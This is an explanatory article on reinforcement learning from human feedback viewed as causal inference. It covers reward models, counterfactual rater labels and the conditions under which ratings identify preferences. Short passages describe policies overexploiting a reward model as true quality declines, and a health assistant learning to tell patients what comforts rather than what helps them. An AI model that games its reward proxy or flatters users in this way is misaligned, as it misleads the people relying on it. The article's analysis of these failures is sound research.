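# Estimating what human raters would have preferred in reinforcement learning from human feedback

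## How human ratings become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A model trained only to predict the next word in a large body of text can continue almost any passage, but its answers are often unhelpful or false. Developers write some ideal answers for it to imitate, but good answers are expensive to write. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. RLHF turns such comparisons into a numerical score and trains the model to produce answers that score well.

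Researchers first developed the technique for simulated robots and Atari games, and then used it to train language models to summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied it to a broad range of written instructions. The resulting InstructGPT models were versions of GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. Developers still use human comparisons, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of that model's training.

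People can rate only a tiny fraction of the answers a model might give, so developers have to infer how the same people would have rated the rest. This is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened under different circumstances.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL gives only the name Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The person comparing the two replies preferred GPT-4's.

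That person is called a rater (also a labeller or annotator in the literature), and the recorded choice is called a label. The question is the prompt, $x$. The replies are the responses, written $y$ and $y'$, or $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser when the distinction matters.

In PRISM, the two responses came from different models. In the standard pipeline, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, both come from the model the developer is about to improve, which has usually already learned to imitate some human-written answers. A language model is a policy in the sense that it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Sampling means drawing a response at random according to those probabilities. The developer samples two responses from the starting policy, a rater picks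 one, and the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ goes into the dataset.

Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts. To save time, they asked each rater to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the responses came from models trained only by imitation, and some came from models that had already had a round of RLHF. The raters whose labels were used in training agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect model of their collective preferences would often mispredict an individual rater's choice.

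### Fitting the reward model

Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response to a prompt has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, a single number, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

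The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either. If $y$ is ahead by 1, the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so raters choose $y$ about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to 88%. We can also estimate the difference in rewards from raters' choices, because it equals the logarithm of the odds. If 73 raters in 100 preferred GPT-4's answer about South Africa to the bare name, its reward would be higher by $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$.

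Nobody observes $r$. Developers estimate it with a reward model $r_\theta$, typically a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the observed picks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big],$$

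where the average runs over the comparisons in the dataset. A pair in which the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1 contributes 0.31 to this average. A pair in which it puts the winner behind by 1 contributes 1.31.

Both formulas contain only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to the South African question therefore changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. This means that a score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another cannot be determined from these comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

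The Bradley–Terry model is used more for convenience than because it has been found to describe people accurately. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it implies consistent rankings, whereas real preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The model also assumes that all raters share one set of rewards, which they do not.

To test how well the fitted model predicts raters' choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the held-out group. Both figures are respectable, since raters themselves agree only about 73% of the time. But although the raters were new, the responses they compared came from the same collection of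 models, and the next stage of the pipeline produces responses that differ from those.

### Optimising the policy

The developer now trains the policy against the reward model. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers that of the others. Over many rounds this pushes up the average score, less a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

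$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

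InstructGPT's developers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Recent pipelines have the same objective, but according to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), they often omit PPO's critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect, and use methods such as GRPO that compare a response with others sampled for the same prompt.

Its exact solution shows what the penalty does:

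$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With $\beta = 1$, scoring 1 higher than another response makes a response about 2.7 times as probable, relative to the other, as it was before. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the penalty is weak, a scoring error too small to matter in a ranking of two responses can therefore greatly change what the policy writes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say that a main reason for the penalty is to keep the policy close to the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate.

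The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the solution above to express the reward as $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so developers can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

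### The labels that raters never gave

The rater of the South African question compared two responses, but would presumably also have had a preference if GPT-4 had left out its advice to check a recent source, or if Flan-T5-XXL had given the right name just as curtly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a notation for such unexpressed preferences. For a given rater, $L(x; y, y')$ is the label that the rater would give on seeing prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $y'$. It is 1 if the rater would prefer $y$, and 0 if the rater would prefer $y'$. The rater has one such potential label for every prompt and pair of responses, including those the rater never saw.

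The idea comes from the statistics of experiments. A patient has one potential outcome with a drug and another without it, and a doctor sees only one of them. In preference data, the prompt and the pair of responses shown to the rater take the place of the drug, and the rater's label takes the place of the patient's recovery. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe the same unit's response to both a treatment and its alternative. One of his examples is a ten-year-old who spends a year in either a new arithmetic course or the standard one, so the test score the child would have earned in the other course is never known.

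Unlike that child, a rater can judge one pair and then another. Holland also considered this solution, which works if the response does not depend on when the treatment comes and if the first treatment does not affect the response to the second. He thought both conditions plausible for a light switch, but they are less plausible for a rater, who may judge the bare answer "Jacob Zuma" more harshly after reading that Ramaphosa is president.

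No rater, however patient, could compare more than a small fraction of the possible pairs of responses to a prompt. If a prompt had only 1,000 sensible responses, there would be 499,500 pairs to judge, and ranking nine responses would cover only 36 of them. Real prompts allow far more than 1,000 responses.

Holland's statistical answer is to estimate an average rather than each individual's preference. The average of $L(x; y, y')$ over a population of raters is the share of them who would prefer $y$. Some raters can supply evidence about one pair and other raters about another, provided that certain conditions hold on which raters saw which pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this share is $\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$, so a difference in rewards summarizes the potential labels of a whole population. As Holland remarked of averages generally, the figure may be irrelevant to any particular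 person when people differ a good deal.

### Why a score is a counterfactual prediction

Raters take no part in optimising the policy. For that stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels; the policy generated new responses and the reward model scored them. The difference between two responses' scores estimates how many raters would prefer one to the other if shown both. Because no rater was shown them, the estimate is a counterfactual prediction about potential labels that went unobserved. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same connection, describing what machine learning researchers call generalisation to new responses as, in this setting, the prediction of potential outcomes.

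A reward model can fit the recorded labels well and still get these predictions wrong. A model that scores factual accuracy and one that scores length and courtesy would both rank GPT-4's answer about South Africa above the bare "Jacob Zuma", so that label can't distinguish between them. If the policy then writes a long, courteous reply that names Zuma and advises the user to check a recent source, the first model will give it a low score and the second a high one. To find out which model is closer to the raters' opinion, a developer needs labels on pairs in which the more accurate answer is the less courteous one, and a dataset may contain few or none.

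Optimisation makes such gaps more dangerous because it steers the policy towards high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the reward model's score typically keeps rising as the policy moves away from its starting point, while the true reward peaks and then declines. Tracing the true curve with fresh human ratings would be expensive, so in 2023 Gao and colleagues introduced a substitute in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the raters and a smaller one is trained to imitate it. Such experiments can measure the divergence exactly, but only for one model imitating another, and people may be harder to imitate.

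One reason developers want to predict unseen ratings is to decide what to train or deploy. A team that has ratings of its old model's responses may want to estimate how raters would judge a new model's responses, preferably before paying for more ratings. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) treat a related case, in which each reader gives a single text a numerical rating, such as a number of stars. They define a language model's value as the average rating that a random reader would give a random text from it. Most of the ratings in that average do not exist because most readers never saw most texts, which is why they class choosing a model as a causal problem.

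The second purpose is to explain failures. Suppose an assistant, after RLHF, tells its users politely and at length that Jacob Zuma is the president of South Africa. If raters would have preferred that reply to a short correct one, the reward model may have reproduced their preference, and the remedy is better ratings. If they would have rejected it, better raters may not help, and the developer should check how the reward model scored the reply and how strongly the optimisation favoured it. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know $L(x; y, y')$ for a pair that no rater saw.

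## What it means to ask what a rater would have preferred

The question of what raters would have preferred can be about an average over many raters, which can be estimated from suitable rating data. It can also be about what one person would have said about a response they never saw, which even unlimited data may not determine. Statisticians call the exact quantity to be estimated the estimand. They call an estimand identified if the distribution of the observable data, together with stated assumptions, allows only one possible value for it.

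The South African question illustrates all the versions. Let $A$ be the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa", let $A'$ be the same name followed by advice to check a recent source, and let $B$ be a paragraph on Ramaphosa's career. Suppose 60% of raters prefer $A$ to $B$ and 70% prefer $A'$ to $B$. We say a rater accepts $A$ or $A'$ if they prefer it to $B$, and rejects it if they prefer $B$.

### Averages over raters, policies and features

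The simplest estimand is the average label for a given pair:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; A, B)] = 0.60.$$

This number depends on whose labels are averaged, since a company's contractors may not share the tastes of its users. It can also depend on screen layout. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that raters may systematically favour the response on the left, in which case swapping $A$ and $B$ changes the number.

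An average can hide groups who disagree. The average within a group is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; A, B) \mid C = c],$$

where $C$ is some characteristic of the rater, such as expertise. Suppose half the raters are researchers, who like a pointer to sources, and half are quiz players, who want only the name. If 30% of the researchers and 90% of the quiz players accept $A$, the overall figure is 60%. If 90% of the researchers and 50% of the quiz players accept $A'$, the overall figure is 70%. A developer who sees only the overall figures would add the advice for everyone, and most of the people it annoys would be quiz players.

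To compare whole models, developers need the average over everything a policy $\pi$ might write:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[L(x; y, y')\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that supplies the competing responses. This is a win rate. If the opponent always writes $B$ and the policy writes $A$ a quarter of the time and $A'$ the rest, its value on this prompt is $0.25 \times 60\% + 0.75 \times 70\% = 67.5\%$. A later section covers the estimators for this quantity. The labels in the formula are ones that raters would give on actually seeing the responses, which may differ from what somebody guesses they would give. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat guesses of this kind, such as a clinician's opinion of how another treatment would have turned out, as measurements with their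 own bias and extra noise.

Developers also ask what a single feature of a response is worth to raters. If $y_1$ has the feature and $y_0$ lacks it but is otherwise the same, the average effect against the opponent $B$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y_1, B)] - \mathbb{E}[L(x; y_0, B)].$$

For the advice to check a source, this is $70\% - 60\%$, or 10 percentage points. It is hard to keep the replies "otherwise the same" because the advice adds length, so the 10 points include raters' reaction to the longer reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness, which writers can rarely combine. An estimate of how much raters value completeness therefore has to specify whether the response may get longer.

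### What one rater would have said of another response

Now take a rater who saw $A$ and $B$ and rejected $A$. Would this rater have accepted $A'$? Over all such raters, the estimand is

$$P\big(L(x; A', B) = 1 \,\big|\, L(x; A, B) = 0\big).$$

It involves two potential labels of the same person, so it depends on how acceptance of $A$ and acceptance of $A'$ go together. Each of the averages above concerns one label at a time, or a difference between two such averages. Write $t$ for the share of all raters who would reject $A$ but accept $A'$. The two known averages then fix everything else in the table:

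| | Accept $A'$ | Reject $A'$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accept $A$** | $70\% - t$ | $t - 10\%$ | 60% |
| **Reject $A$** | $t$ | $40\% - t$ | 40% |
| **Total** | 70% | 30% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so $t$ lies between 10% and 40%. Since 40% of raters reject $A$, between 25% and 100% of those raters would have accepted $A'$. At the lower end, the advice moves 10% of raters from rejecting to accepting and none from accepting to rejecting. At the upper end, it moves 40% from rejecting to accepting and 30% from accepting to rejecting. The average effect is 10 percentage points in both cases.

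Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first presented in 2000, derived such limits for any cause and effect that each take two values. They write $y_x$ for the event that the outcome would occur under treatment $x$, and $y'_{x'}$ for the event that it would fail to occur without the treatment. The probability that both hold for the same person is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS. If nothing affects both who gets the treatment and how they respond, then

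$$\max\big[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{PNS} \;\le\; \min\big[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')\big].$$

With $A'$ as the treatment, $A$ as its absence and acceptance as the outcome, this gives the range from 10% to 40%. Dividing by $P(y' \mid x') = 0.4$ gives the range from 25% to 100% for what they call the probability of sufficiency. In epidemiology, that is the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have fallen ill if exposed. Its counterpart, the probability of necessity, matters for assigning blame and is discussed later.

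Tian and Pearl found the limits by treating the unknown shares as variables in a linear program and computing the smallest and largest values that the data allow. They proved that the limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without stronger assumptions. More labels would let us estimate the 60% and the 70% more precisely but would not narrow the range from 25% to 100%.

Information about the raters can narrow the limits. In *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, Cai (2012) computes the limits within each group and then combines them, which needs no new assumption. Among the researchers, 30% accept $A$ and 90% accept $A'$, so between 60% and 70% of them must reject $A$ and accept $A'$. Among the quiz players, 90% accept $A$ and 50% accept $A'$, so the range is 0% to 10%. Since the groups are the same size, the overall share is between 30% and 40%, and at least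 75% of those who rejected $A$ would have accepted $A'$. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the method by using incomplete knowledge of what causes what to narrow the limits, and *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends it with formulas for outcomes with more than two values, which would cover raters who may also declare a tie.

### Assumptions that pick a single number

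A developer who wants one number has to assume something about how each rater's answers are related. Tian and Pearl consider monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never turns a good outcome into a bad one. Here it means that nobody who accepts $A$ would reject $A'$. Under this assumption, $t$ is 10%, and 25% of those who rejected $A$ would have accepted $A'$. Monotonicity is reasonable when a change is unlikely to displease anyone, such as correcting a spelling mistake. It fails for the quiz players, whose acceptance falls from 90% to 50% when the advice appears, although this drop is not visible in the overall averages.

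The Bradley–Terry model can also be taken as a description of how a rater chooses. Suppose that each response has a fixed reward, that the rater's impression of it adds random noise, and that the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choices between any two responses obey the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose also that the rater's impression of $B$ would have been the same whichever response it was compared with. A rater who picks $B$ over $A$ but $A'$ over $B$ then ranks the three responses in the order $A'$, $B$, $A$.

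Under this model a response comes first with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Setting the weight of $B$ to 1, the weight of $A$ is $60/40 = 1.5$ and that of $A'$ is $70/30 \approx 2.33$. So

$$P(A' \succ B \succ A) = \frac{2.33}{2.33 + 1.5 + 1} \times \frac{1}{1 + 1.5} \approx 0.48 \times 0.40 \approx 0.19.$$

About 19% of raters would reject $A$ and accept $A'$, or 48% of those who reject $A$. But if the noise were drawn afresh for every comparison, including the noise on $B$, the two answers would be independent, and the share would be $0.4 \times 0.7 = 28\%$, or 70% of those who reject $A$. Both versions predict the same average for every pair, including that 61% of raters would prefer $A'$ to $A$, so averages alone cannot show which is right.

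Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced Gumbel noise as a tool for counterfactuals about individual cases. They wanted a mechanism with a property they call counterfactual stability. If we observed one outcome, a different action could have produced another only if it multiplied that other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. A mechanism has this property if it attaches independent Gumbel noise to each possible outcome and keeps the noise fixed when the action changes. They stress that data cannot distinguish their mechanism from others that give the same probabilities.

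Their model gives 10% rather than 19% when it is applied directly to the labels "accept" and "reject". Replacing $A$ with $A'$ multiplies the probability of acceptance by $70/60 \approx 1.17$ and that of rejection by $30/40 = 0.75$, so nobody who accepted $A$ could have rejected $A'$. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two outcomes their property always implies monotonicity. The 19% comes from attaching the noise to the responses instead, which lets a rater happen to like $A$ and dislike $A'$. The answer therefore depends on what the developer attaches the noise to, as well as on the choice of the Gumbel distribution.

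Oberst and Sontag used their model mainly to find cases to review. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, standard methods rated a learned treatment policy above the simulated physicians' policy, although it was worse. The counterfactual model overestimated the learned policy just as much overall. But it identified the 10% of patients who had died and whom, by its estimates, the learned policy would probably have saved. In one such case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the model had no glucose readings. Developers could similarly use counterfactual labels to choose which comparisons to show a person again.

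### Asking the same rater again

Since raters are usually still available, a developer could show the same person $A$ with $B$ on Monday and $A'$ with $B$ on Thursday. This yields a pair of answers from each rater, which averages over different people can't provide. The pairs are harder to interpret because raters may remember their first answer, and may answer inconsistently even when they have forgotten it.

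In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) repeated an early question at the end of a web survey, on average 127 questions and 20 minutes later. When asked to reproduce their earlier answer, 60% of respondents succeeded, and the researchers estimated that 17% of those did so from memory. Longer gaps within the survey made no visible difference, and neither did a one-minute task designed to interfere with memory. People also like to appear consistent, so a rater who remembers rejecting $A$ might reject the similar $A'$ for that reason alone, and the developer would underestimate how many raters the advice persuades.

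After a longer wait, raters are less likely to remember their earlier answers, so repeating the question gives a better view of the noise in their judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, reports a small test in which ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of responses, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may not have been reversals, and ten people are too few for a precise figure. Still, they agreed with themselves no more often than OpenAI's contractors, working on other material, had agreed with each other.

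Some judgements are steadier than preferences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and later rated the same pairs again in reverse order. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. People can repeat a judgement after a delay, so part of the instability in preference ratings seems to come from being asked what they prefer.

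Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that a rater may sometimes have no preference to report. In PRISM they found a person who had rated the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They read the first case as an answer with no opinion behind it, and the second as an opinion formed on the spot that depended on whether the reply struck the rater as balanced or evasive. They had selected cases with large differences, so these examples don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a potential label isn't always a fixed fact about a person that exists before anyone asks for it.

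A better description gives each rater $i$ a personal chance $p_i(A)$ of accepting $A$. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, assume that a rater's answers on separate occasions are independent once this stable part of the rater is given. They use repeated labels on one pair to measure lasting disagreement between raters, which matters when developers pool ratings. Under the same assumption, answers to two different pairs reveal

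$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - p_i(A))\, p_i(A')\big],$$

the share who reject $A$ on one day and accept $A'$ on another. If all raters were alike, it would be 28%. With the researchers and quiz players, and everyone within a group alike, it would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5) = 34\%$, or 85% of those who rejected $A$. Re-asking can therefore uncover groups that the developer knew nothing about.

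It still doesn't recover what the rater would have said on Monday. If all raters are alike and each answer is partly random, the Monday and Thursday answers together give 28% whether the share at a single moment would have been 10%, 19% or 40%, because the rater's mood and attention have changed by Thursday. This hardly matters for deciding how to train a model, since the rater won't be in Monday's mood again, but it matters more for explaining one particular label.

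### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Suppose now that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and that a developer has unlimited labels for every pair of responses to every prompt. In the example, the reward for $A$ is then higher than the reward for $B$ by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, and the reward for $A'$ is higher than the reward for $B$ by $\ln 2.33 \approx 0.85$. But the reward is still only partially identified, because its zero point is arbitrary. Adding any number $c(x)$ to all the rewards for a prompt $x$ fits the labels equally well.

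Whether this ambiguity does any harm depends on how the reward function is used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) propose that ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Training a policy passes this test because adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ by the same amount for every response to a prompt, and that amount cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Predicting which of two responses to a prompt raters would prefer also passes. A filter that blocks every response scoring below 3 fails, as does a ranking of prompts by how well the assistant handles them.

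Skalse and colleagues study a broader setting, in which an agent takes a sequence of actions and raters compare whole sequences or parts of them. They show that raters who make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model describes provide more information than raters who never make mistakes. A rater who always picks the better option gives the same label whether that option is better by 0.1 or by 10. A fallible rater errs more often when the options are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. An agent needs to know the size of such gaps when outcomes are uncertain, for example to decide whether a sure but mediocre result is better than a gamble between a very good and a very bad one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most kinds of data, except error-free comparisons, is harmless for finding the best policy in a fixed environment.

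Moving a learned reward to a new environment is riskier. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0, so data that reflect only the average cannot distinguish the two pairs. If the action always leads to the second outcome in the new environment, its reward is 1 under the first pair and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data have this weakness, as demonstrations by an expert do, the learned reward can take any value wherever the environment has changed. Bradley–Terry comparisons of full sequences avoid this problem because the rater sees which outcome occurred. They still do not determine the reward of anything that could not happen in the original environment, which could matter for a chat assistant that later gains the use of new tools.

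These results also depend on what raters respond to. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the usual account, in which people compare the total reward they see in each clip of behaviour, with one in which they compare regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. One clip might show a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual account predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because that car has lost nothing so far, while the regret account predicts that they will prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whereas choices based on total reward do not always do so. Regret also predicted people's choices better in a simple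 driving task. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text. The regret account assumes that people can recognise good behaviour, though Knox and colleagues concede that this is less true of people without expertise.

### Preferring, preferring with better information, and benefiting

A rater's potential label depends on what the rater knows when giving it. Suppose a long, courteous reply names Jacob Zuma as president of South Africa and a short one names Cyril Ramaphosa. A rater who has not followed South African politics might choose the long reply, so that $L = 1$. The same rater might have chosen the short one if they had first read that Zuma left office in 2018. If $L_I$ is the label a rater would give with extra information $I$, then $L_I = 0$ in this case. Both labels correctly describe what the rater would have preferred,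 but with different information.

Ordinary rating data provide evidence about $L$. To learn about $L_I$, a developer has to give some raters the information, for instance by placing a reliable source beside the responses, and compare their labels with those of raters who didn't have it. The result depends on which information the developer chooses and perhaps on how it is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 out of 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. There may be no single answer that a rater would give if "fully informed".

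Even a well-informed person can prefer something that does them no good, so what users would prefer is also distinct from what is good for them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Letting users do the rating doesn't remove the problem. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged replies to their own past queries, but their choices still recorded which reply they wanted, not whether it helped them.

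Finding out whether the response a rater chose was really better requires data on what happened afterward. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes training medical AI on cases where clinicians overrule it, notes that standard RLHF has no such data. Patients' later health could provide it. But each patient receives only one treatment, so a developer would still have to estimate how the patient would have fared under the other, just as they would have to estimate what a rater would have preferred.

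Which of these quantities a developer should want depends on why raters' judgements count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons they might. Raters may be extending the designers' judgement to more cases, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority over how the system should behave. If a label is evidence, a rater's ignorance is a defect, so $L_I$ is the better target. If raters have authority, the developer has more reason to respect the choice they actually make. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its purpose. For the South African question, a developer could check raters' accuracy labels against the public record and leave their tone labels as they are.

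## Conditions under which the ratings answer the question

The average label for a pair of responses is taken over a whole population of raters, but a dataset contains labels only from the raters who saw that pair. If 600 of the 1,000 raters who compared $A$ with $B$ chose $A$, a developer would like to conclude that 60% of all raters would choose it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that this conclusion follows from three standard conditions in causal inference.

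Let $X$, $Y$ and $Y'$ be the prompt and responses in a randomly chosen record, and $L$ its label. Consistency means that if the rater saw $(x, y, y')$, the recorded label is the potential label $L(x; y, y')$. No confounding means that potential labels are independent of $(X, Y, Y')$, so that knowing which comparison a rater received tells us nothing about the rater's tastes. Coverage, or positivity, means that every comparison we ask about had some chance of appearing. Then

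$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] &= \mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y') \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'] && \text{(no confounding)}\\
&= \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'] && \text{(consistency)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Without confounding, the raters who saw the pair are a fair sample of all raters, and coverage guarantees that some raters saw it. Consistency lets us replace their potential labels with the labels in the dataset. The final expression contains only observable quantities, so we can identify the average potential label and, from it, the Bradley–Terry difference in rewards.

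The algebra is short, but its result is valid for real rating data only if the conditions hold. Developers need assumptions of some kind because the distribution of the data doesn't determine causal quantities by itself, a general point made in *Causal Foundation Models* (2026).

### What the rater actually saw

The notation $L(x; y, y')$ includes only a prompt and two responses. A real rater also sees a screen layout, a question and perhaps some other responses, and any of these can change the label. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) cites the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's distinction between consistency and "treatment-variation irrelevance", the assumption that different versions of a treatment have the same effect. Showing $A$ on the left and showing it on the right are two versions of the same comparison. If the version matters, $L(x; A, B)$ has no definite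 value until the developer specifies a version or mixture of versions.

It is unclear how much response order affects people's choices. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 returning participants from the PRISM study saw replies from four models side by side in random positions. A language model simulating the same participants showed stronger position biases than they did. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in many languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average.

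Order effects are fairly easy to repair. According to *DIAL* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model can treat display order as an extra variable. In the simplest version, the response on the left gets a bonus $\delta$:

$$P(\text{left response wins}) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}} + \delta\big).$$

If $A$ leads $B$ by 0.41 in reward and the bonus $\delta$ for being on the left is 0.17, raters choose $A$ 64% of the time when it is on the left and 56% when it is on the right. A developer who always put $A$ on the left would record 64% and could not separate the reward from the bonus. Random placement gives the average, 60%, and lets the developer estimate $\delta$.

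How the question is worded and how raters are trained can also affect the ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare clips of a vehicle collecting points in a simple game whose scoring never changed. Some participants saw each clip's total points or regret while they chose, some were trained to judge by one of these quantities, and some got a differently worded question. Displaying the quantities and training people both brought their choices close to the intended rule, while rewording the question had a significant effect only in some settings. The effects may differ in size for chatbots, because most chatbot ratings concern a single reply, and the rules compared in the study largely coincide in that case.

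A rater's preference between two responses may also depend on the other responses on the screen. Ouyang and colleagues' raters ranked several responses at a time, so nobody saw most of the resulting pairs in isolation. Treating these pairs as ordinary comparisons is harmless only if a third response doesn't change the preference between the other two. But a rater who likes the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" might, for example, start to want a source after noticing that another reply names Jacob Zuma. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) points out that standard reward models assume such changes don't happen, an assumption called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It argues that this assumption can lead training to reward responses that people don't prefer, with especially bad results when each query contains four responses.

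Consistency also fails if the system records the wrong choice, and raters may not notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised specific details of the response they had rejected.

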